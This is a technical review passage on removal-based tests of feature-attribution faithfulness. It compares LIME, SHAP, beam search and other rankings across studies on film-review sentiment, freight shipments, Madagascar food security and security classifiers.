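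The words in a 19-word sentence can be ranked in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways, which is too many to try. Zhou and Shah instead use beam search, which builds the ranking from the top down.

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend it with each word in turn, to get one candidate per word.
3. Score each candidate on the values of k it already covers.
4. Keep the best B candidates, where B is the beam size, and drop the rest.
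5. Extend each survivor with every word it doesn't yet contain, and repeat until all the words have a place.

Model A, with its two redundant features, shows why B matters when we search for the order with the highest comprehensiveness. With B = 1, the search removes x3 first, because removing it lowers the output by 2, while removing x1 or x2 alone does nothing. The finished order has D(k) values of 2, 2 and 8, which total 12. With B = 2, the search also keeps the candidate that starts with x1. Removing x2 next brings D(2) to 6, so the search finishes with SHAP's order of x1, x2, x3, whose D(k) values of 0, 6 and 8 total 14.

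Zhou and Shah ran the search with B = 100 to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The model was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They removed words by deleting them.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flip rate at k = 1 | Share of words removed before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
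| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

Beam search scores 0.058 higher than LIME and 0.128 higher than SHAP on comprehensiveness. With B = 1, it already scores 0.717 and takes 0.38 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

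LIME beats SHAP on comprehensiveness by 0.070, a larger margin than beam search has over LIME. The two nearly tie on sufficiency. LIME also leads at k = 1, though only by 2.5 percentage points, and fewer words have to be removed to change the predicted class when LIME ranks them. These results and LIME's lead on BERT in the study by Atanasova and colleagues are moderate evidence that LIME tends to do better than SHAP in removal tests on transformer text classifiers. Both experiments used models that are now several years old.

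Occlusion ranks words by the effect of removing each one alone, so no method can exceed its 26.4% flip rate at k = 1. LIME nearly matches it. Beam search does slightly worse than LIME at k = 1 because it sacrifices a little there to improve its average over all k. Occlusion has much lower comprehensiveness than LIME or SHAP, despite having the best flip rate at k = 1.

### Training a network to rank pixels

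Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise the areas under the insertion and deletion curves directly. They tested images, but the idea is close to Zhou and Shah's. Instead of starting a new search for each input, as beam search does, Møller and colleagues train a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank the pixels in one pass, which takes about 0.004 seconds per image. For each training image, they pick values of k at random, keep only the top k pixels and adjust Ra-NEM so that the classifier still gives a high probability to the class it originally predicted.

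Møller and colleagues score each method by subtracting its deletion area from its insertion area. On 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 and Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, averaged 0.343. They did not test LIME or Kernel SHAP, so the margin of 0.151 applies only to Grad-SHAP. Ra-NEM had the highest score on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. They suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts a ranking without checking it against the classifier's output.

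They also argue that optimising the insertion area optimises the deletion area too, but they formally define deletion as removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which is insertion run backwards. The usual deletion test can favour a different order when features interact.

### Is the highest-scoring order the soundest?

These results are a problem for anyone who uses the removal test to choose between LIME and SHAP. If the score measures soundness, the optimised ranking is the soundest explanation available, and there is little reason to use either method. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to accept that the score measures something else.

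The usual objection to the optimised ranking is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. A search could exploit quirks of the model. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident on inputs with most of the words removed, even when the remaining words looked like nonsense to people. A search might pick a word because deleting it from one odd fragment changes the output sharply, even though deleting it elsewhere does not. LIME and SHAP are less exposed to this problem because they average a word's effect over many fragments.

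Zhou and Shah tested this objection by adding random noise to the words' positions in each ranking, which shuffled them slightly. If the search had relied on lucky fragments, its score should have collapsed. Its score fell a little faster than the others but stayed highest, even when the noise swapped many words. The beam-search ranking also scored best on the share of words removed before the prediction flipped, a measure the search did not optimize.

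Zhou and Shah then tested the rankings against known answers. They assigned sentiment labels at random, planted words that revealed the label and retrained the model, so that it had to use the planted words to do well. Every ranking except those based on gradients identified a single planted word almost perfectly. The table shows precision in the harder cases, which is the share of planted words that appear among the same number of top-ranked words. "Both" means that they altered texts of both classes, and "one" means that they altered only one.

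| Ranking | Inserted sentence, both | Inserted sentence, one | Replaced words, both | Replaced words, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Beam search had the highest removal score by a wide margin but clearly won only one of the four cases. Zhou and Shah point out that this case closely resembles the removal test, since removing the inserted sentence restores an ordinary text. SHAP had a lower removal score than LIME but found more of the replaced words. Precision isn't a perfect measure of soundness either, since the replacements cover about 27% of the words and the model may need only a few of them. Still, the table is a good reason not to equate a higher removal score with a sounder ranking, especially among methods that all do far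 better than random.

Zhou and Shah nevertheless recommend their search to practitioners. They reply more broadly that definitions and tests of importance are interchangeable. For example, LIME would get a perfect score on a test that measured closeness to LIME's explanation. A test therefore needs its own justification, and Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by whether they help people do something useful, such as discovering that a model relies on a spurious clue.

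Møller and colleagues defend the optimised score differently. They think keeping as much of the prediction as possible for each number of features, as an optimal insertion curve does, is a reasonable goal in itself. To reduce the risk of exploiting one setting, they train with random values of k and three kinds of replacement value. Training with random noise alone lowered the score on one classifier only from 0.468 to 0.465, although the test used zeros and blur.

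They also concede that a single ranking can be optimal at every k only if the best set of k features always contains the best set of k − 1. They call this monotonicity and accept that it is arguably unrealistic for many models. Model B violates it because the best single feature to keep is x3, which gives an output of 4, but the best pair is x1 and x2, which gives 6. Møller and colleagues note that the alternative to a compromise is to report a different explanation for each k.

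## Freight shipments: LIME, SHAP and random order from k = 0 to 10

The text studies mostly averaged over k or set it as a percentage of the words. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) instead replaced a fixed number of features, from zero to ten, and reported figures for k = 5.

Their data cover 5,964 international shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies. The models predict whether a shipment went by air or by surface (truck or ship), and about 76% went by air. Of the 47 features, four are numerical: quantity, value, unit price and weight. The other 43 are binary, one for each of 38 destination countries and five product groups. Balfaqih and Arief left out freight cost because it nearly reveals how a shipment was sent.

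The researchers trained six models: a logistic regression, three neural networks of increasing size, a random forest and gradient boosted trees. The models' average accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. The researchers randomly split the data into training and test sets 100 times, retrained the models each time, and computed explanations for the first 20 splits.

### Settings that affect the two rankings

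Kernel SHAP used 25 background points and 400 coalitions (subsets of features left in place) for each explained shipment. This took 10,000 model runs per shipment, so Balfaqih and Arief explained only 100 of the 1,193 test shipments in each replication. For 47 features, the default limit in the official software is 2,142 coalitions, more than five times the 400 used here.

Too few coalitions make the ranking noisy. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that nearly all of Kernel SHAP's error comes from random variation between samples and very little from bias. For a close variant of the method, they show that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions.

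Balfaqih and Arief checked their code on the logistic regression, where an exact formula exists, and the scores agreed to within 0.000005. But this doesn't show that 400 coalitions are enough for the other five models. Kernel SHAP fits an additive model to the sampled outputs, and a logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, so any reasonable sample gives a perfect fit. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), sampling each coalition together with its complement also gives exact results for interactions between two features, but not for interactions among three or more. Tree ensembles can easily contain these larger interactions.

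The background set is also small, at 25 points. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew random background sets of 100 to 1,000 patients for a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. SHAP's rankings fluctuated less as the sets grew, and the most and least important features were more stable than those in between. Balfaqih and Arief chose their points by clustering, which should represent the data better than a random 25, but if the points are real shipments, they cover at most 25 of the 38 countries.

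LIME used 1,000 random perturbations and a ridge penalty on large coefficients. It added Gaussian noise to the feature values without binning them, so it ranks features roughly by slope. Agarwal and colleagues prove this result for continuous features, but 43 of the 47 features here are binary, and adding noise to a country indicator gives it a value that no shipment has.

Tree models make this worse, because they respond to an indicator only when it crosses the midpoint between 0 and 1. Zambia receives 7.3% of the shipments, so after standardisation the midpoint lies 1.9 units from either value. Balfaqih and Arief don't report the width of their noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of one unit, only about 3% of the perturbed copies would cross the midpoint for Zambia. For Ghana, with 42 shipments, almost none would, and LIME would miss the feature even if the trees relied on it for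 shipments to Ghana.

### One ranking per model or one per shipment

Balfaqih and Arief don't say whether they removed each shipment's own top features or the same features from every shipment. Their description suggests that they used one merged ranking for each model and replication. They say they replaced the top k features "for each model", and they measured the effect on the test data, although they had computed SHAP explanations for only 100 of those shipments. They define SHAP's merged importance in the usual way but don't explain how they merged LIME's scores.

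With a merged ranking, the test might remove the Nigeria indicator from a truckload bound for Zambia, for which that indicator is already 0. *From What to How* (2025), which explains a model that matches images with text, runs the two versions as separate tests. If the freight rankings are merged, the results below are weak evidence of how well either method explains a single shipment.

### Results at k = 5

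For each model, Balfaqih and Arief replaced the top k features with their training means and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability of air transport. For random order, they averaged over 20 shuffles.

| Ranking | Prediction change (points) | Range across six models | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 | 14.0 to 24.4 | 22.5% |
| LIME | 16.3 | 9.2 to 23.7 | 17.8% |
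| Random order | 4.7 | 3.5 to 7.2 | 5.2% |

SHAP's lead looks larger on the flip rate, which is the cruder measure. That lead amounts to about 56 more changed predictions in a test set of 1,193 shipments.

The study plots the curves for every k from 0 to 10 but gives numbers only for k = 5. Both methods' curves rise much faster than the random one. The plot isn't precise enough to measure SHAP's lead at k = 1 or k = 10, or to show whether LIME leads at any k. The test stops after removing about a fifth of the features, and the curves have to meet only when all the features are removed.

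### What the random-order control shows

There is strong evidence that both rankings beat random order. Even in the model where LIME did worst, removing its top five features changed the predictions by 9.2 points, while removing five features in random order changed them by at most 7.2 points in any model. In a second version of the test, SHAP's ranking beat all 20 shuffles in each of the 120 combinations of model and replication. Balfaqih and Arief do not report this count for LIME.

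Random order is easy to beat here, however. About 63% of random sets of five contain none of the four numerical features. Fourteen of the countries have fewer than 20 shipments each, so removing one of their indicators hardly affects the other 99% of the data. A ranking made without seeing the models, with the four numerical features first and then the countries with the most shipments, would probably beat random order too. The control shows that LIME and SHAP separate important features from unimportant ones, but comparing them with this ranking would be a harder test of whether they capture anything specific to a particular model.

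The size of the advantage also depends on the data. Delbianco and Tohmé tested TreeSHAP on a model that forecasts the size of retail orders from 15 features. Averaged over all removal steps, random order scored 0.325, which is 83% of TreeSHAP's 0.390. In the freight test at k = 5, random order achieves only 26% of SHAP's change. Part of this difference comes from averaging over every k, which includes the late steps where all curves converge. Part is probably due to the many freight features that barely matter.

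### Training means and random draws

Replacing a binary feature with its training mean gives it a value it never takes in the data. Nigeria receives 12.5% of the shipments, so removing its indicator sets it to 0.125. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with replacement values drawn at random from the training data, which keeps every indicator at 0 or 1, and averaged the results over five draws.

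| Ranking | Change with means (points) | Change with random draws (points) | Standard deviation with random draws, over 20 replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 | 19.3 | 0.8 |
| LIME | 16.3 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| Random order | 4.7 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

All three changes are larger with random draws than with means, probably because of how the data are structured. Suppose that switching the Nigeria indicator from 0 to 1 always raises the predicted probability by 20 points. In a tree model, replacing the indicator with its mean, 0.125, has the same effect as setting it to 0, so only the predictions for shipments to Nigeria change, and the average change over all shipments is 2.5 points. A random draw also switches the indicator to 1 for some shipments to other countries, which raises the average to 4.4 points. In a linear model, both replacements give an average change of 4.4 points.

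Random draws also tend to move the numerical features further from their original values than replacing them with the mean does. For a normally distributed feature, the average distance is about 1.4 times as large.

The clear gap over random order remains when the replacement value changes, so fractional indicators don't cause it. But SHAP's lead over LIME shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4, so nearly a third of that lead depended on the replacement value, which is unrelated to either explanation method. Random draws also create unrealistic shipments, because they treat the features as independent and can give one shipment two destinations.

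### Whether SHAP's lead is real

SHAP's and LIME's ranges across the six models overlap almost entirely. SHAP could still lead in every model, but the ranges show that the size of its lead varies. SHAP changes the predictions by at least 14.0 points in every model, so it leads by at least 4.8 points in the model where LIME changes them by only 9.2. Because SHAP's lead averages 2.0 points over all six models, it averages at most 1.4 over the other five. In the model where LIME reaches 23.7 points, SHAP leads by at most 0.7 and may be behind.

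A paired comparison would give a better answer. This would mean subtracting LIME's change from SHAP's for each model and replication, on the same shipments and with the same random draws, then testing whether the average difference is zero. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses a paired test to compare an attribution ranking with random order, based on the gap for each of 30 sales series. Balfaqih and Arief used paired tests to compare the models' accuracy but report none comparing SHAP with LIME.

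The test would need a correction, because the 20 replications reuse the same shipments and their training sets overlap. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, explains that the resulting correlation can't be estimated from the data and describes an approximation by Nadeau and Bengio. With R replications, n_test test cases and n_train training cases, the corrected standard error of the average difference is

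$$\mathrm{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The correction can be large. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), it reduces a t statistic of 4.42 to 1.73, which turns a highly significant result into an inconclusive one.

The correction could also make SHAP's lead on the freight data non-significant. With random draws, the standard deviations across replications are 0.8 for SHAP and 1.2 for LIME. If the two methods' results varied independently, s would be about 1.44. SHAP's lead of 1.4 points would then have a t statistic of 4.3 without the correction and 1.8 with it, while the 5% level requires about 2.1. But both methods explain the same models, so their results probably rise and fall together, which would make s smaller. A correlation above about 0.3 would make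 the lead significant even with the correction. The study doesn't report this correlation.

Testing every k from 1 to 10 on all six models would take 60 comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) corrects for this when it compares explanations of small language models that return decisions with probabilities. On ordinary texts, LIME and Kernel SHAP nearly tied. In one task, the average drop in probability was 0.663 for LIME, 0.658 for Kernel SHAP and 0.195 for random order.

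The same study also used planted code words, any one of which was enough to trigger a decision. When a text contained three of them, Kernel SHAP ranked all three at the top in all 28 cases, while on average only 57% of LIME's top three were code words. The difference was highly significant after correction. The code words are redundant in the same way as the features in Model A, and a near tie on average can hide this redundancy. The freight data may contain similar redundancy, since quantity, weight and value all tend to grow with shipment size.

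Even a significant lead wouldn't show that SHAP's ranking is sounder, because LIME's use of slopes puts it at a disadvantage in this test. In a linear model where Nigeria and Ghana have equally strong effects, LIME's score after standardisation is about 4 times as high for Nigeria as for Ghana. SHAP's average absolute score is about 16 times as high for Nigeria, and so is the average change in the prediction when the indicator is replaced with its mean. LIME would therefore rank rare destinations too high for this test while describing the slopes correctly.

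LIME and SHAP can give the same feature opposite signs. For an air shipment of test kits to Nigeria, SHAP gave the quantity a positive score in most models, while LIME gave it a negative coefficient. Both can be right if larger quantities favour surface transport and this quantity is below average. Converting LIME's slopes into contributions before ranking, as for Model C, would make the comparison fairer. Without that conversion, SHAP's lead of 1.4 to 2.0 points is weak evidence that its explanations are sounder.

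### Models that rely on different features

Balfaqih and Arief also compared SHAP's five most important features between models using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. The average over the 15 pairs of models was 0.44, or about three shared features out of five. The lowest was 0.11, or one shared feature. The logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on countries and product groups, while the other three models relied more on the numerical features.

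These explanations can disagree and still be sound, because each describes only one model. If one bank refuses an applicant because of existing debt and another refuses the same applicant because of missed payments, sound explanations of the two decisions will name different features. The disagreement is a problem for someone who wants to learn what determines freight transport in the real world, since several accounts fit the data about equally well.

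Balfaqih and Arief also conclude from the removal test that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models. The test partly supports this, but it checks each ranking only on its own model. A more direct check would remove one model's top five features from another model. If removing them changed the second model's predictions as much as removing its own top five did, the different lists would be weak evidence of real differences between the two models.

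*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) reports a related check on models that predict house prices and wine quality with similar accuracy. When two models had different top features, each should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. With SHAP, this failed in 76% of cases for houses and 66% for wine, close to the rate for random attributions. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method. However, their models were mostly similar in type, and the housing test used only boosted trees. Real differences are more likely between a logistic regression and a random forest.

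Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are sound either. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every input in all 27 models. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether that feature really dominates or LIME obscures differences between the models.

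## Food security in Madagascar: the gap from 3 to 82 removed features

The freight study gave figures for only one value of k. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) removed 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 of the 83 features, spanning nearly the full range of k. They presented the method in February 2026, and the full results followed in August.

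The data are 253 records from Madagascar, which the models sort into four malnutrition classes. The features include rainfall, cyclones, transport problems, nutrition surveys and food trade. The researchers trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost (a form of gradient boosted trees), then trained a version of each with regularisation, which reduces fitting to noise in the training data. They ran the removal test on 30 test records.

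### A score that falls when the prediction moves

The study's score, which it calls fidelity, is

$$F_k=1-\frac{\bigl|f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\bigr|}{|f(x)|}$$

where x^(k) is the record with its top k features replaced. Ralinirina and colleagues take a value near 1 to mean that the removed features matter to the model. On this reading, LIME explains the neural network better than SHAP does, with 0.984 against 0.839 at k = 3.

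However, the formula gives a score near 1 when the prediction hardly moves. Replacing the loan applicant's existing debt lowers the estimate from 0.70 to 0.45, so the score at k = 1 is 1 − 0.25/0.70, or 0.64. Suppose a bad explanation ranks the applicant's postcode first, although the bank's model ignores it. Replacing the postcode doesn't change the estimate, so the score is 1, the highest possible.

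The February abstract describes masking the features an explanation identifies as crucial and observing how much the model's performance drops. A larger drop should therefore count in the explanation's favour, but it lowers F_k.

The test probably removed the top k features, so lower values of F_k are better. The published reading would be right if the test had kept those features and replaced the others. In that case, keeping 82 of the 83 features should barely change the prediction, and the score should be close to 1. For the neural network, the score is about 0.73 with both methods, lower than at k = 3, as expected when features are removed.

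### Which direction is better in other studies

Researchers use similar names for scores that run in opposite directions, so it is easy to misread them. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, use Fidelity+ for removing the top features and Fidelity− for keeping only those features. A good ranking has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. In *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains models of financial text, Fi₋(k) is the effect of removing the k lowest-ranked of d features. This is the same as keeping the top d − k, so a low score is again better, but k counts the features removed rather than those kept.

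*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) uses the simplest version. It masks the five features with the largest absolute SHAP scores and averages the drop in the predicted class's probability, without subtracting the result from 1. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares six scores for text classifiers, including the first four in this table.

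| Score | What happens to the input | What it measures | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | lose the top words | drop in probability | high |
| Sufficiency | keep only the top words | drop in probability | low |
| Most informative token | lose the top word | 1 if the class flips, otherwise 0 | high |
| Fraction of tokens | lose words in ranked order | share gone when the class flips | low |
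| F_k in the Madagascar study | lose the top k features | 1 − relative change | low |

Scores can also conflict even when readers interpret them correctly. Chan and colleagues found that, for one sentence from a film review, LIME ranked first of four methods on the fraction of tokens and last on sufficiency.

### The neural network from k = 3 to k = 82

The relative changes below are this reference's own recalculation, 1 − F_k. SHAP's lead is its relative change minus LIME's.

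| k | F_k, SHAP | F_k, LIME | Relative change, SHAP | Relative change, LIME | SHAP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.984 | 0.161 | 0.016 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.976 | 0.193 | 0.024 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 0.734 | 0.957 | 0.266 | 0.043 | 0.223 |
| 41 | 0.703 | 0.773 | 0.297 | 0.227 | 0.070 |
| 82 | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.265 | 0.266 | −0.001 |

Removing SHAP's top three features changes the prediction by 16%, while removing LIME's top ten changes it by only 4%. SHAP's lead grows until k = 10, where removing its top features has six times the effect of removing LIME's. LIME makes up most of the difference by k = 41, so many of the features that affect the prediction must be between 11th and 41st in LIME's ranking. The methods tie at k = 82, so a study that tested only that value would have found no difference between them. A tie is expected there because only one feature keeps its original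 value, and the curves have to meet at k = 83, when all the features are removed.

SHAP's change falls from 0.297 to 0.265 between k = 41 and k = 82. *Shapley in Context* predicts that the effect of removal will grow steadily with k, but a fall alone does not mean the ranking is bad. In the loan example, D(k) fell from 0.42 to 0.40 when income was removed last, because income had been lowering the estimate.

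LIME's results at the two largest values of k have a further problem. Ralinirina and colleagues report using default parameters, and LIME's documented default for tables is ten features per explanation, which is too few for k = 41. LIME's change rises after k = 10, so the test must have replaced more than ten features. The researchers may have raised the limit or merged the lists from many records, but the code may instead have added the other 73 features in an arbitrary order. If the order was arbitrary, only the results up to k = 10 would test LIME's ranking.

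The same conversion also reverses the published comparison for the random forest, but SHAP's lead is small. So the wide gap on the neural network doesn't hold for every model, even with the same data and explanation methods.

### The flat XGBoost curve

XGBoost's score is about 0.62 at every k, a relative change of about 0.38. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat curve to overconfidence. They say the overfitted model gives extreme probabilities, so the score no longer differs between values of k.

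*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) offers some support. For models with an F1 score of 95 to 100, a removal score called Selectivity dropped to about 0.28 to 0.31 for LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. This suggests that ranked removal changes the output relatively less when a model performs very well. But if a model's output didn't respond to removal, its curve would be flat near 0. XGBoost's prediction has already moved by 38% at k = 3, more than the neural network's does at any k in the table.

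The curve could also be flat after the first three removals because the ranking is good. If XGBoost relies almost entirely on three features and the ranking puts them first, replacing the other 80 will make little difference.

Both explanations may be partly right. If f(x) is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and the model is always nearly certain, each record's relative change is close to 0 when the predicted class stays the same and close to 1 when it flips. An average of 0.38 over 30 records would then mean about 11 flips. Overconfidence would explain why each change is close to 0 or 1, but not why the number of flips stays the same from k = 3 to k = 82.

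Three measurements would help to separate the explanations:

- The log-odds at each k. If they keep moving after k = 3 while the probabilities stay put, overconfidence is hiding later changes. If the log-odds stop moving too, the first three features probably account for the whole effect.
- The prediction with only the top three features kept. It should stay close to the original if those three carry the prediction.
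- The change after removing three random features. If this is also about 0.38, the model reacts to almost any replacement, and the flat curve is no evidence for the ranking.

Ralinirina and colleagues found that after regularisation the score again varied with k, particularly for the neural network. This fits their explanation that overconfidence was the cause, but regularisation can also make a model spread its reliance over more features. The change would then build up more gradually as k grows, even if overconfidence had played no part.

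The study also reports that SHAP gave XGBoost importance vectors of all zeros. A zero vector doesn't rank the features, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which are removed first. All-zero scores also conflict with the large prediction changes. SHAP's scores sum to the output minus its average, so all-zero scores mean that the output equals its average. A model that separates the four classes well can't produce average outputs for every class and record. SHAP may have explained a class whose output barely varies, while the removal test measured another class. A list of the features removed from each record would help show whether this happened.

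The level of 0.38 also does not show that XGBoost's explanations are better than the neural network's. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Normalized AOPC* with two linear models whose true attributions are known. For an input of all ones, the true contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the features in the correct order changes the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second. Both rankings are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies on fewer features.

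Interactions between features have a similar effect. With two pairs of features worth 0.7 and 0.3, the best possible average is 0.60 if one member of each pair is enough and 0.925 if both are needed. Edin and colleagues therefore search for the lowest and highest scores any ranking could achieve on each input, and rescale the scores so that these become 0 and 1, as the kidney benchmark did with its worst and best methods.

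Without those limits, readers can use the Madagascar scores to compare LIME with SHAP on one model, but the scores are a poor basis for comparing XGBoost with the neural network.

### Dividing by the original prediction

F_k divides each change by the original prediction. This can't affect which method wins on a single record, since both methods' changes have the same divisor. It can affect which method wins on an average over records, because a change of a given size counts for more when the original prediction is small. Here is an invented example with two records and two rankings, P and Q.

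| Original prediction | Change, P | Change, Q | Relative change, P | Relative change, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

P has the larger average change, and Q has the larger average relative change. The study reports only relative changes, so the neural network's figures don't show how many percentage points either ranking moved the prediction.

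The divisor also depends on what f(x) is, which the study leaves unclear. A four-class model returns four probabilities per record. If removing features changes these from 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, F_k is 0.75 for the first class, 0.33 for the second and −1 for the third, although the model and the altered record are the same. If f(x) were a log-odds value instead, the formula would divide by zero at a probability of 0.5, where the log-odds are 0.

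The explanation methods may have explained different outputs. By default, LIME explains class 1 for tabular data, which is the second class when counting from 0. Unless the researchers changed this setting, LIME would have ranked features for the second class even when the model predicted another. This might explain why removing LIME's top ten features had so little effect on the neural network.

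By default, SHAP's software explains an XGBoost model's raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities. In a four-class model, each class's probability depends on all four raw scores. A feature that adds 1 to every raw score gets a positive SHAP score for each class, but replacing it leaves all four probabilities unchanged. A ranking of features can therefore be correct for the raw scores and still do badly in a test on probabilities.

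### What the direction does to the Trust Score

The study's Trust Score combines fidelity and robustness to small changes in the input, weighted equally. For the neural network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP scores 0.729.

The fidelity term matches the average of F_k over the five values of k, so the robustness terms can be calculated from the published totals. The other figures in this table, including the reversed scores, are this reference's own calculations.

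| Component | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| Average F_k | 0.885 | 0.764 |
| Published Trust Score | 0.812 | 0.729 |
| Average relative change | 0.115 | 0.236 |
| Trust Score with fidelity reversed | 0.427 | 0.465 |

Reversing the fidelity term puts SHAP ahead, because its advantage in the removal test is larger than LIME's slight advantage in robustness. SHAP would stay ahead as long as fidelity made up more than about 27% of the total.

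The reversed scores are low partly because even replacing 82 features changes the network's output by only about 27%. They are useful for ranking the two methods, but a score of 0.465 doesn't mean SHAP failed the audit. The average also includes k = 41 and k = 82, where the methods have similar or equal results. Over k = 3, 5 and 10 alone, the average relative change is 0.207 for SHAP and 0.028 for LIME.

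### Thirty records and no random order

SHAP's lead of 0.145 at k = 3 is an average over 30 records, so the leads on individual records add up to about 4.4. Five records could produce that total if, on each, removing SHAP's top three features eliminated most of the prediction and removing LIME's changed nothing. Per-record results would show whether SHAP leads on most records or only a few.

The study also did not test removing features in random order. About 68% of random sets of three features would contain none of SHAP's top ten, so removing three at random might well have changed the neural network's prediction very little. LIME's change of 0.016 at k = 3 may be no better than what a random ranking would produce.

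Removing features in a random order would also have helped check whether higher or lower scores are better. Chan and colleagues measure how often a score ranks an explanation from a real method above one with random values. Reading the score backwards turns a success rate of 80% into 20%, ignoring ties. If shuffled rankings had produced a higher F_k than SHAP's on the neural network, the researchers would have had good reason to question whether a higher value was better.

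With only 253 records for 83 features, a different sample could produce models that rely on different features. The smallest class has just three cases, so the study provides almost no evidence about explanations for that class.

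## Malware and intrusion detectors: ties, and cases where LIME leads

SHAP led LIME on the freight data and on the Madagascar neural network. On detectors of malware and network attacks, LIME has often done as well or better. Some researchers in this field call the removal test "descriptive accuracy", the name that Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, gave it. They define it as

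$$\mathrm{DA}_k=f_c\bigl(x\text{ with its top }k\text{ features set to }0\bigr)$$

where c is the class the model originally predicted. This is the score that remains after the removal, f(x) − D(k), so a lower value is better.

### Four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four neural networks from the security literature of 2017 and 2018:

- Drebin+ flags malicious Android apps, using thousands of features such as the permissions an app requests.
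- Mimicus+ flags malicious PDF files, using 135 yes-or-no features.
- DAMD flags malicious Android apps from their raw instructions, of which one app can have 520,000.
- VulDeePecker looks for security holes in snippets of C and C++ code, each 50 tokens long.

For the first two systems, the researchers removed a feature by setting it to 0. For DAMD, they replaced it with an instruction that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker they replaced the token with a vector of zeros. They plotted the score at each k and reported the area under each curve.

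| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |

LIME beats SHAP on all four systems, by about 0.3 on three of them. If the area is the average remaining score, as its scale suggests, removing LIME's top features changed the predictions on those three by about 0.3 more, on average, than removing SHAP's. The smaller gap on DAMD means little, because neither method found features that mattered much. LIME used only 500 altered copies of each app, far too few to estimate separate effects for hundreds of thousands of instructions.

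The result applies to one version of LIME. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own, with a different distance measure from the usual one and a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. For SHAP, they used the published Kernel SHAP software. The table also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show whether SHAP's 0.891 on Drebin+ is better than removing features in random order.

SHAP sometimes returned no ranking. For one harmless Android app, it gave every feature a score of zero. Warnecke and colleagues explain that a few features make an app look malicious, while a great many make it look harmless. Setting random features of a harmless app to 0 therefore rarely changes the predicted class, and the regression has nothing to fit. They found that an explanation can work if as few as 5% of the altered copies change class, but only 31% of the harmless apps in the Drebin+ data reach that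 level. As with the all-zero scores in the Madagascar study, the removal order then depends on how the software breaks ties. LIME has the same weakness, so this alone can't explain its lead.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation to anyone with access to the network's internals, and LIME to anyone without it.

### Malware in a computer's memory

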